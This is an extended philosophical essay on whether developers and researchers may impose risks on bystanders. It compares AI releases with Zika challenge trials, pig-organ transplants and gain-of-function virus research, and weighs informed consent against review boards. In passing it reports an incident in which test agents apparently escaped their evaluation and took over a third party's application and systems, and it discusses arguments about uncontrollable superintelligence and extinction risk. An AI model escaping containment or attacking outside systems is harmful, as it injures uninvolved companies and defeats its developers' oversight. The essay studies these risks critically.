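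It is hard to decide what counts as the system. Road traffic benefits nearly everyone, but it includes drunk driving. Anyone defending a risk will want to describe the system broadly, so that its benefits count in favour of the act in question, while anyone objecting will describe it narrowly.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) offers a procedure that helps to apply the condition. The first step is to sort the people concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide about it. These roles can overlap. A motorway driver, for example, has all three. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided and stood to benefit, while Hugging Face was exposed. But Hugging Face could also benefit if such tests led to safer models, and it distributes open-weight models that strangers could use to attack other companies, including OpenAI. One can therefore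 at least argue that the risks between the two companies are mutual. The argument is much weaker for the Modal customer whose application the agents took over, because that customer had probably never exposed OpenAI to a comparable risk.

In Fried's exchange, people accept risks from others in return for permission to impose similar risks themselves. A driver and a pedestrian can change places, but a nurse in Lagos cannot release a risky AI system of her own. The largest risks look mutual because an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too, but the nurse still gains no similar freedom to impose risks.

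She may still benefit, perhaps a great deal, if AI brings better medicine or cheaper education. But Hansson's condition requires that the arrangement be to her advantage, and people differ in what they would gain. To get a cure, a dying patient might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse. Whether the arrangement is to her advantage also depends on the alternative. If slower development would bring the nurse the same benefits a few years later at much lower risk, the extra risk of hurrying mainly serves the companies that want to be first. A developer could reply that delay also harms people, including patients who die before the cure arrives. So AI development as a whole might meet Hansson's condition even if a particular hurried release did not. Judging either one requires some idea of how large the risk is.

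### Small risks that add up

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Writing in August 2025, he compares this with OpenAI's upcoming release of GPT-5. He argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because nobody could reliably estimate the risk, billions of people might die and Altman had not asked them. Häggström admits that a useful model is worth far more than five minutes, which makes the trade-off less one-sided than the driver's.

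Häggström then considers a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is eight billion divided by a million, or 8,000. This calculation treats extinction as no worse than eight billion separate deaths and leaves out any lives the model might save. It also assumes that a tiny probability can be multiplied by an enormous loss, which decision theorists dispute because a large enough imagined loss could then outweigh anything else. If the calculation instead uses the ten thousand trillion future people whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks possible, the same risk gives ten billion expected deaths. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but declines to forbid a release on that basis alone.

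An expected number of deaths also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. Each person's risk here is one in a million, the same as for people downstream of the chemical. If eight billion people ran independent risks of that size, roughly 8,000 would almost certainly die. If they shared a single risk, probably nobody would die, but there would be a one-in-a-million chance that everyone would, leaving no one to repair anything or learn from the mistake.

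The estimated probability may be wrong. Experts have made mistakes before, and Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for non-experts, the chance of another mistake may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its analysis is badly flawed and the true risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, of which about ten in a million comes from the possible flaw.

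Some people have said how much existential risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02. Häggström takes this as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson would let AI development continue. This reading is looser because it drops the guarantee of getting the answers.

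Other readers took the number for an estimate of the actual risk. Aaronson corrected them in his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, and separately gave a probability of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He later explained, in *On being wrong about AI*, that he had taken the geometric mean of the probability his most worried friends would consider sane, about 50 per cent, and the one his other friends would, about 0.1 per cent. He was half joking, but the method suggests how imprecise such figures are. Aaronson may accept a 2 per cent risk for himself, but that does not give him the authority to accept it for a neighbour who would accept none.

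Häggström warns mainly against applying such a figure to each release separately. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98 to the power of *n*. It falls from 50.3 per cent after 34 releases to 49.3 per cent after 35, which makes a catastrophe more likely than not. Häggström himself says only "a few dozen releases".

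This calculation assumes that every release carries a separate 2 per cent risk, even after all the earlier ones have gone well. The danger might instead depend on a fact common to all the releases, such as whether current training methods produce hostile systems at all. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each release carries a 2 per cent risk and that none carries any. She should put the chance of a catastrophe within 35 releases at about 25 per cent. If all 35 went safely, her confidence in the dangerous possibility should fall from 50 to about 33 per cent. A single safe release should reassure her very little. Humanity survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that August, but it would have done so 98 times out of 100 even if the risk had been 2 per cent. Later models may also be more dangerous than earlier ones because they can do more, in which case fewer than 35 releases would carry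 the same total risk.

These doubts change the total, but they are no reason to judge each release by itself. If the most risk humanity should bear in total were 2 per cent, and developers expected to make 35 equally risky releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,730. The releases need a shared limit on their combined risk, and open-weight models would keep adding to that risk for as long as people ran them.

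Nozick raised the same problem for lesser dangers. Many acts can each be too safe to worry anyone but frightening in total. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, since some could go ahead without harm, so someone has to decide which to allow. He thought that taxing the acts, or choosing the most valuable, would require a central authority, and that nobody in a state of nature is able or entitled to make the choice. An AI company can track its own risks, but it doesn't know how much of the acceptable total risk its competitors already impose, and it has no right to claim the rest for itself.

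## Bystanders in medical and pathogen research

Suppose a healthy man lets researchers infect him with influenza to test a vaccine. He goes home while still contagious and infects his sister. He had read about the risks, signed a form and could have refused. Doctors had checked that he was fit and looked after him while he was ill. His sister may be pregnant or have weak lungs, but nobody examined her or asked her anything. Medical guidelines and scholars disagree widely about people in her position. Some offer them more protection than they offer volunteers, and others hardly mention them.

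### The case for equal protection

The simplest reason to protect the sister as well as the volunteer is that she matters as much as he does. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch has pointed out that bystanders and participants are moral equals, so it is hard to justify giving bystanders weaker protection, as US rules do (cited in Steel, *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, 2026).

In *The Patient as Victim and Vector* (2009), Margaret Battin and colleagues argue that bioethics developed around patients whose illnesses endangered only themselves, and so neglected the fact that a person with an infectious disease is both a victim and a possible source of infection. Most people will at some time be in both positions. Someone who did not know whether she would be the volunteer or a person he infected would therefore find it hard to accept a rule that protected only the volunteer.

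Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, reject a sharp division between participants and everyone else when research threatens public health. They argue that research ethics has concentrated on human subjects, while laboratory accidents have been treated as an occupational health problem. An experiment that could start a pandemic may have no human subjects, in which case the principles that protect subjects don't apply. Evans and colleagues would apply two requirements of the Nuremberg Code to such experiments: the results must benefit society and be unobtainable by other methods, and the humanitarian benefit must be in proportion to the risk.

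Neither of these is the Code's requirement of consent, so one can hold that researchers owe bystanders the same care they owe subjects without holding that researchers must ask each bystander for permission.

Equal treatment also depends on which subjects one compares the bystanders with. A volunteer may consent to considerable risk, but US review boards generally waive consent only when the risk is minimal. The sister did not consent, so she is more like a subject whose consent was waived than like her brother. If the comparison is fair, researchers may expose her to much less risk than him.

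### Using people and endangering them

The philosopher Alec Walen argues in *Using, Risking, and Consent* (2020) that researchers need consent from their subjects more often than from bystanders. In Walen's view, researchers use subjects as a means of getting results, so they must normally have subjects' consent before exposing them to any substantial risk. Bystanders may face similar risks, but researchers do not use them.

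The influenza trial illustrates the difference. The researchers would learn nothing about the vaccine if the volunteer never caught the disease, but the trial would have gone just as well if his sister had lived in another country. One argument that this difference matters morally is that the two refusals take different things from other people. If the volunteer refuses, the researchers lose only the use of his body, to which they had no claim, whereas if his sister refuses, she stops a project that he and the researchers could have carried out without her. A power to stop other people's projects needs more justification than a power to decline to take part in them.

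The researchers had no use for the sister's infection, but that doesn't weaken her complaint about it. Walen's argument, though, is about when researchers need permission, and a project can be wrong for other reasons. A factory that poisons a river, for example, may have no right to poison the people downstream, even though it doesn't use them.

The distinction gives a fairly clear answer about the Zurich AI experiment on Reddit. The researchers used the posters as a means, because without the posters' reactions they would have had no deltas to count. But Walen's consent requirement applies to substantial risks, and the university considered the study's risks minimal. Someone who accepts both Walen's principle and the university's assessment could conclude that the researchers did not need consent on this ground. Objections to the deception and the profiling would then have to rest on something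 else, such as the posters' right to decide whom they confide in.

OpenAI's tests were different because their measurements did not depend on Hugging Face's systems. On Walen's view, Hugging Face therefore had a weaker claim to be asked for consent than the Reddit posters did, although it suffered a more serious intrusion. It could still complain that OpenAI had taken too little care, which is the better complaint anyway, given the warnings in May and June.

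The answer would change if a developer decided that dummy targets were too artificial and deliberately let its agents attack real companies. The companies' defences would then be part of the experiment, and the developer would need the companies' permission, as security firms do before trying to break into a client's network. A developer that leaves a connection open because it cares little what happens is harder to classify. It doesn't use the strangers' servers, since it gains nothing from them, but few people would think much better of it for that.

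Walen's distinction could also distort study design. Researchers can make an infection trial easier for volunteers by sending them home earlier, which shifts some of the danger to their families. If consent were required only for the risk to volunteers, researchers would have an incentive to do this. A limit on the risk to bystanders removes that incentive. The best-known attempt to set such a limit came out of a proposed Zika virus trial.

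### The Zika panel

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers under controlled conditions, often to test a vaccine faster than they could by waiting for people to fall ill. In 2016, during the Zika epidemic, two US government bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, received a proposal for such a trial. No vaccine or treatment existed, and infection during pregnancy could cause severe brain damage in the child. The two institutes held an expert meeting in December and asked an independent committee of nine, chaired by Seema Shah, to consider whether, and under what conditions, a trial could be ethical. In its February 2017 report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), the committee concluded that a trial could be justified in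 principle but that the conditions for it did not exist at the time.

The known risks to volunteers were not the main obstacle. Most adults infected with Zika have no symptoms. The most serious known danger was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and the best estimates put it at 1.1 to 2.3 cases per 10,000 infections. The committee found the known risks roughly comparable to those healthy volunteers accept in early drug trials, although much about the virus remained unknown.

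The committee worried more about the risks to other people. In a US registry of more than 400 pregnancies, 6 per cent of the infected women had a fetus or infant with birth defects, rising to 11 per cent among those infected in the first three months of pregnancy. A Brazilian study found adverse outcomes in 46 per cent of infected pregnancies, compared with 11.5 per cent of uninfected ones. The virus could spread through mosquitoes, sex and blood transfusions, and a case in Utah, in which a son apparently caught it from his father, was unexplained. One woman had caught it from her partner between 34 and 41 days after his infection, whereas most challenge studies isolate volunteers for no more than ten days.

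The committee decided that risks to third parties "are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero". It reasoned that third parties usually cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. Some are children, who could not give valid consent even if asked. The committee also feared a public backlash, since people react especially badly to risks they did not choose, and vaccine researchers need large numbers of healthy people to trust them.

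It based its standard of near-zero risk to bystanders partly on a comparison between Zika studies and other research. Early drug trials rarely endanger people outside them, and researchers who infect volunteers with malaria or dengue can isolate them until they test negative. The comparison shows that those fields can meet the standard, but it gives less reason to think that a slightly higher risk would always be wrong, particularly if a trial promised to prevent thousands of birth defects.

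The committee also suggested ways to meet the standard. Researchers could isolate volunteers for longer, run the trial where no local mosquitoes carry Zika, and require effective contraception. They could also enrol only women. Zika is very dangerous in pregnancy, but a female volunteer can consent and take precautions against becoming pregnant, whereas a male volunteer's partner may not know that she is at risk. Enrolling only women gives the decision to the person best placed to make it, although it doesn't protect a fetus if the precautions fail.

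A second problem was the trial's uncertain value. According to a commentary from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, researchers were already planning field trials of candidate vaccines. So it was not clear that infecting volunteers would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risks to them or to bystanders.

### How near to zero

The committee gave no number for near-zero, and under a strict reading even the small risk that malaria trials pose to bystanders would exceed it. The committee cites a report on 532 volunteers whom researchers had infected with malaria. About a fifth had at least one severe symptom, such as fever or headache, but none developed complicated malaria or suffered lasting effects, because effective treatments exist. A volunteer is very unlikely to infect neighbours through mosquitoes. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies*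 reports that researchers isolate volunteers anyway, and that in some malaria-endemic countries they have run the trials in cities without the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

Suppose one volunteer in 1,000 slipped away while contagious, and one in 100 of those infected a neighbour. A trial with 50 volunteers would then have about a one-in-2,000 chance of giving someone outside the trial a treatable disease. A strict rule would still require the researchers to reduce that chance if they could. People routinely impose comparable risks on others, for instance by going to work with a cold that could be influenza.

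*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* presents rigorous containment and isolation as a way to make third-party consent unnecessary, but notes that isolation is a considerable burden on participants. It adds that researchers who accept some risk of transmission could watch for infections in the surrounding area and compare the strains with the one they used. This surveillance lets doctors treat bystanders early, though it cannot prevent the first infection.

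A good safety record is also weak evidence that a risk is near zero. Even if it were certain that none of the 532 volunteers had infected anyone, the usual statistical bound would rule out only rates above about one in 180. Confidence in malaria trials comes mainly from knowing how the disease spreads. A volunteer can't pass it on through mosquitoes without being bitten by the right kind. Researchers lacked this knowledge for Zika, and the committee wanted them to obtain it before infecting anyone.

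By the same standard, OpenAI should not have resumed its evaluations in July 2026 until it could show how the agents had escaped and that they could not escape again. A few days without incident after the repairs would not have been enough.

### Pig organs and the people at home

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissues into people, raises the question of consent within the patient's household. A pig's kidney could carry a virus to the patient, who might pass it to a partner or carer and through them to the public. Doctors have worried most about retroviruses that are part of every pig's genome. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that pig tissue has not transmitted one in any preclinical or clinical trial, but that the possibility still calls for careful breeding, testing and long-term monitoring.

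This consensus, prepared by about 40 specialists from 14 countries, rejects requiring close contacts to consent before a patient can be enrolled, except where the law explicitly requires it. The working group on ethics argued that such a requirement would take a decision away from a competent patient and give it to other people. The group proposed that doctors instead tell household members, carers and sexual partners about the possible infections, the symptoms to watch for and the monitoring they recommend.

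This argument from the patient's autonomy is incomplete, because a patient's right to decide about her own body doesn't ordinarily include a right to decide what infections her husband is exposed to. A stronger argument against giving him a veto is that many of the patients would probably die before a human organ became available, so a husband who could refuse would have power over his wife's life. He would also have no authority to accept the risk for the neighbours, who could catch the same virus.

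Education supplies two of the three things that the Zika committee thought bystanders lacked. The husband knows about the risk and can take some precautions, even if he has no say in the research. Whether this is enough depends on how serious the danger is and whether he can realistically avoid it. Education gives less choice to a carer who would have to leave home to avoid the danger.

The Zika volunteer and the transplant patient also differ in what they stand to gain. The transplant patient may have no other chance of survival, while healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from an infection, so nobody's life depends on infecting them in particular. An AI developer that wants to run a risky test is closer to the Zika researchers, because its survival isn't at stake in the way the patient's is. It could still adopt the educational part of the consensus by warning the companies its agents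 are most likely to reach.

### Experiments that could start a pandemic

In gain-of-function research, scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, usually to understand how natural outbreaks might arise. If such a pathogen escaped, it could infect people anywhere, so everyone is a bystander. In 2012, two teams reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The remark appears in Selgelid (2016), *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that the US National Institutes of Health commissioned.

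Supporters expected the experiments to help health authorities recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics doubted these benefits and feared bioweapons and laboratory accidents. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work from January 2012 to February 2013. In 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

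The two sides disagreed widely about the size of the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated it by multiplying two probabilities. They used the records of US high-containment laboratories to put the chance of someone catching the pathogen at 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year, meaning one year of work in one laboratory. They used epidemic models to put the chance of that infection spreading around the world at 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of starting a pandemic in each laboratory-year. Allowing for how many people such a pandemic might kill, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The higher figure corresponds to a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 1.4 billion people.

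Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that the general accident rate did not apply to his laboratory, which had stricter precautions and vaccinated its staff. He estimated the risk to be many orders of magnitude lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby had. They stood by their estimate in a published answer.

Fouchier had a fair point about the accident rate, because an average over many laboratories and pathogens may overstate the danger in a particularly careful laboratory. But extremely low estimates usually come from multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A tired or badly trained worker may neglect several at once. Hansson's warning about expert error also applies to these low estimates. The higher estimate is uncertain too, since its range spans a factor of 700 and its upper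 end assumes that a laboratory strain would spread easily among people and remain about as lethal as H5N1 has been in known human cases.

Whether the experiment meets the near-zero standard depends on which estimate is used. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing over a billion people is clearly not near zero, but Fouchier's figure might be. People therefore have to agree on whose estimate to use before they can apply the standard, and a researcher who wants to do the experiment is probably not the right person to decide that.

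#### Safer experiments

Asking whether the dangerous experiment is necessary avoids part of this dispute. Lipsitch and Galvani's *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) bases this question on the Nuremberg Code's rule against risking lives for benefits that safer methods could provide. In *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), a reply to Fouchier and his fellow influenza researcher Yoshihiro Kawaoka, they argued that there were safer and better ways to study flu transmission.

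The United States adopted a version of this idea when it ended the funding pause on 19 December 2017. Under the new framework, an agency could fund research on enhanced pandemic pathogens only if the project met eight principles. One principle required that no equally effective and less risky method could "address the same question". Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objects that this wording excludes almost nothing, because a different method nearly always addresses a slightly different question. Researchers can therefore truthfully say that their project meets the requirement.

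He argues that the deciding factor is whether another experiment would serve the same purpose, such as developing a vaccine or improving surveillance. He cites an analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which found the risky method uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in research on SARS and MERS. The counts give every goal equal weight, though one of the nine might matter more than all the others together. The risky method was still uniquely useful for some goals, and the US government let some MERS experiments continue during the pause because they aimed to develop an animal in which researchers could study the disease.

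Defenders of the experiments reply that altering a virus is the only way to prove that it can become transmissible, and that scientists should be free to choose their questions. Evans answers that funders already choose among questions and society already restricts experiments on people. Requiring scientists to pick the safer of two experiments that serve the same end asks little more of them.

His argument applies readily to AI evaluations. Developers usually test a model's hacking skill to decide which safeguards it needs. If a test on machines with no outside connection would lead to the same decision, a developer can't justify a connected test just by saying it measures something slightly different.

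#### Selgelid's scale

Selgelid, whose framework the US advisory board drew on, avoids pass-or-fail conditions. He sets out eight dimensions on which a study can do better or worse:

- the importance of the research question
- the proportion of benefit to risk
- the effort to minimise risk
- how manageable the risk is
- justice in who bears it
- democratic decision-making
- the quality of the evidence
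- acceptance in other countries

The better a study does on all eight criteria, the more acceptable it is. Consent is not one of them. The closest to it are democracy, which requires decisions to reflect the public's values and attitude to risk as far as possible, and justice, which counts against a study if the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit or will not be compensated.

This framework lets a large benefit make up for a large risk. Selgelid says that the more important a study is, the more willing people should be to accept risks that might prove unmanageable. The Zika committee, by contrast, would allow almost no risk to bystanders whatever the benefit. Selgelid's approach suits cases in which refusing to do research could also cause many deaths, for example by delaying a vaccine. Its weakness is that an enthusiastic reviewer can rate a project's importance so highly that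 it outweighs everything else, whereas a firm limit is harder to evade.

Several principles of the 2017 framework resemble Selgelid's, but a project had to satisfy all of them. They required independent expert review, benefits that justified the risks, a capable institution and an ethical justification that took respect for persons into account, but they did not require anyone to ask the people at risk.

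US policy has since become stricter and less settled. In May 2024, the White House science office issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern such as China and Iran, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. It gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order also called for a strategy to govern such research when no federal money is involved and grant conditions therefore do not apply. The Common Rule likewise does not cover private AI developers working without federal money.

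### Review in place of consent

If researchers can't ask everyone at risk for consent, they can at least let someone else examine the risk and refuse permission. Members of the Zika committee proposed this in a later *Science* article, *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). The article recommended a new review mechanism that would address, before a study began, both the risk to bystanders and the problem of research whose value to society depends on circumstances, as the Zika trial's value depended on the progress of other vaccine studies.

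The University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* explains that scientists, funders and review boards have decided at their own discretion whether a study endangers outsiders. Shah praised the precautions in malaria trials but warned that other researchers may never consider bystanders, because there is no accepted trigger for doing so. For AI, a trigger could be a test in which a model has the means to attack other people's systems or the developer has switched off safeguards.

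Reviewers can judge technical evidence that few bystanders would have time to study. But bystanders did not choose the reviewers, and a board's approval is not a decision by the people at risk. Hawthorne and colleagues recommend including patients and community members on the bodies that oversee xenotransplantation. One or two such members can raise objections that specialists miss, but they can hardly represent everyone a virus might infect.

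Stanford University has tried a form of review that covers AI research and considers risks to people other than the research subjects. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Ethics and Society Review*. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to people elsewhere in the world, and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The programme releases no money until the researchers complete the process.

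Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at the university. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from 37 to 77 per cent. Even so, the review apparently changed projects without antagonising the people who had to use it, which is notable because researchers often complain that ethics review is paperwork.

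The survey measured researchers' opinions of the process, so it could not show whether anyone outside the university was safer. The researchers also wrote the first account of the risks, so a danger that neither they nor the panel thought of would have gone unexamined. The panel's influence came from the grant, so teams with other funding did not have to submit anything. A company that finances its own models would have to give a similar panel power over its budget before the panel could delay a test.

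## Informed consent from everyone exposed

A developer that puts strangers at risk could justify itself most directly by asking for their consent first. Critics of the leading AI companies point out that none of the companies has done so, and some conclude that the companies have no right to proceed. Taken literally, this view would let one person stop a test or a release by refusing consent.

### The charge that nobody gave permission

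*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accused governments of neglecting their duty by letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He made the remark to the news agency AFP at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. His complaint is about governments, although the image also suggests victims whom nobody asked. A government could answer the charge as Russell put it by examining the companies' plans and allowing only what it judged safe, without asking citizens for their consent.

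Russell also believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop racing but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. A company that waited for everyone's permission would have the same problem.

Häggström contrasts a taxi driver, who at least asks the passengers for permission, with Sam Altman, who had asked few people or none about GPT-5. He writes that, at first glance, it seems immoral for Altman to risk someone's life without that person's informed consent.

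One could argue for requiring consent from everyone exposed by treating the release of AI systems as research on the public. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation and describes individuals as the subjects of an experiment on society. If that is right, the companies releasing these systems owe people roughly what a drug researcher owes volunteers.

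The comparison fits only some of the people exposed. A company that records how users react to its chatbot, and alters the chatbot accordingly, is studying them. But if a fraudster uses the chatbot to cheat a pensioner, the company learns nothing from her loss and probably never hears of it, so she is a bystander. Few people think carmakers needed everyone's consent to sell cars, even though releasing any new product is an experiment in the loose sense that nobody knows all its effects beforehand. The case for asking bystanders for consent therefore has to rest on their right to refuse a risk, whether or not anyone is studying them.

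### One refusal is enough

The bioethicist Darryl Macer wrote that researchers who release genetically modified insects should obtain the consent of "any person potentially affected". Steel, who works at the US National Institutes of Health, quotes Macer and considers what would happen if bystanders had the same right to refuse as participants. Nearly every clinical trial affects outsiders, even if only by making it harder to park near the hospital. Each of them would have to agree, and any of them could later stop the trial by withdrawing.

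Suppose 999 people in every 1,000 would agree to a certain test, and that they decide independently. A village of 1,000 would then have a 37 per cent chance of agreeing unanimously, and a town of 10,000 would have a chance of about one in 22,000. An AI release that affects millions of people has no realistic chance of unanimous consent. Some people would also refuse for reasons unrelated to the danger. A competitor whose servers a test might reach, for example, could refuse in order to delay a rival.

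Hansson argued in 2006 that attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business had failed, partly because it gives each person a veto. As Häggström presents the problem, a veto for everyone would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich. A weaker rule would leave some people without what Hansson calls "the right to opt out", and he thinks it inappropriate to call such a rule informed consent.

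Someone who already wants to prohibit the most dangerous AI may not mind that giving everyone exposed a veto would block it. But she would have to explain why the same principle doesn't prohibit bridges and vaccine factories. She could limit the veto to catastrophic risks, which a bridge does not create. People would then need to agree on which risks are catastrophic before anyone could use the veto, and they don't agree on this for AI.

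One of Hansson's two further objections is that nobody can identify the affected people precisely enough to ask them. For AI, this means that whoever draws up the list of affected people decides whose refusal counts, and in practice that would be the developer.

Hansson gave the most weight to the other objection, that informed consent lets people only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they may want a say in shaping it. If a developer asks a hospital supplier to accept the risk of a test with a live internet connection, the supplier may want to know why the test needs one. A defender of consent can reply that the power to refuse also lets the supplier bargain, for example by offering to agree to an isolated test. That is a good reply when one supplier is dealing with one developer. But if thousands of people each set their own conditions, there may be no version of the test that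 satisfies them all, and someone still has to decide which versions to put to them.

Steel also argues that, even if asking everyone were easy, people can't all have a right to forbid actions that put them at risk. A man who drives to work slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies, but if he stays in his flat, he slightly raises the chance that his floor collapses and kills the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a right to refuse, because if both did, he would have no permissible option.

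This argument refutes a right to veto every risk. It is a weaker objection to a right to veto only large risks, because neither driving nor staying at home creates a large risk. It also depends on the man endangering someone whichever he chooses. By contrast, a developer that decides not to train a new model does not put patients in danger, even if they wait longer for a drug that the model would have helped to find.

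The dilemma does arise for models already in use. Suppose a developer suspects that criminals can use a model it has released to break into hospitals. A realistic test might hit a bystander's servers, but without the test the hospitals remain exposed to a danger that the developer created. Both the bystander and the hospitals could object. The developer can avoid the dilemma by shutting the model down while it looks for a safer test, but only if it hosts the model itself and hasn't published the weights.

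### What a consent form would have to say

Even someone the developer could find and ask would need a description of the risk, and people dispute such descriptions more in technology than in medicine. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, compares the two. Patients and doctors mostly agree about the aim of a treatment, and experts describe its risks in a fairly uniform way, so the patient only has to judge whether the risk is worth taking. Technology serves many aims, and people disagree about them. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, thought the masts served only luxury and called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". On the dangers of radiation, they cited scientific publications that public advisory bodies considered unreliable.

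AI developers would have the same difficulty. An honest consent form for the release of a powerful model would have to address the chance of a catastrophe. Aaronson has suggested about 2 per cent for the race to build generative AI. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance that AI eventually causes human extinction above 99 per cent, according to his interviewer in The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast. The three figures measure slightly different things, but that doesn't explain why they are so far apart. If a form listed all three, each reader would have to judge a question on which specialists disagree.

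Asveld concludes that consent to technology requires a fuller procedure than consent to treatment, one that also covers the project's aims, but that the individual's judgement should be less decisive. The first claim is persuasive. She defends the second by arguing that in technology people cannot easily separate how large a risk is, which experts usually know more about, from whether to accept it. But doctors must respect a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion even when it rests on a factual mistake. The more important difference is scale, which Asveld deliberately leaves out of her comparison. The patient's refusal mainly affects her own treatment, whereas an opponent of the phone mast would take it away from everyone else.

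### Consenting to the unknown

Yampolskiy's work suggests a more radical objection, that even asking everyone would not help. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer. *Building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette*, an article he co-wrote, explains that control would require people to explain and predict an AI's choices, and to verify both the explanations and the predictions. Nobody can explain the decisions of today's systems, and nobody could accurately predict what a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would do to reach its goals. If informed consent requires understanding, it seems that nobody can give it for such a system.

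The lack of an explanation for how an AI system works probably doesn't, by itself, rule out consent. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't know exactly how they work. Patients can consent to them because they know what usually happens and how often it goes wrong. Yampolskiy argues in The Great Simplification that without an explanation nobody can guarantee what a system will do next, which is true, but patients also consent to operations without guarantees.

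Consent also doesn't require people to predict everything a system will do. A beginner at chess can't predict a champion's moves, but he can predict that he will lose and still agree to play. Similarly, Yampolskiy can't predict the steps a superintelligence would take, but he is confident about the outcome, and anyone who believed his forecast would know enough to refuse consent.

The remaining difficulty is ignorance about the danger itself, and whether people can still consent depends on what is unknown. A volunteer in the first human trial of a drug may hear that it could damage her liver and that nobody knows how likely this is, but she can still decide whether to take that risk. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, defend this view for engineered nanomaterials, which are designed at the scale of billionths of a metre and whose toxicity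 scientists had not settled. Against the objection that people can't give informed consent when the information doesn't exist, they point out that many approved drugs turn out to have unexpected side effects, and that trial participants accept even more uncertainty. They conclude that whoever imposes the risk must be open about what nobody knows.

Consent is harder to give when nobody can list the possible outcomes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods humans could come up with, and that humans are in a similar position when they try to imagine what a superintelligence might do. In The Great Simplification, he contrasts this with flight-scheduling software, which a tester can check for predictable mistakes, such as a departure after the date the passenger has to arrive. A tester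 has no list of predictable mistakes for a system that does new physics.

Drug volunteers also accept outcomes that nobody has thought of, but a trial limits what they can lose. The volunteer risks her own health, doctors watch her, and she can leave if something unexpected happens. A company could consent in a similar way to an attack that nobody can describe in advance if it gave the developer a copy of its network with no real data on it. The company would know the most it could lose, even if it didn't know how the loss might happen. Nobody can set such a limit for a system that humans can't control, and, as Yampolskiy says, existential risks allow no second chance.

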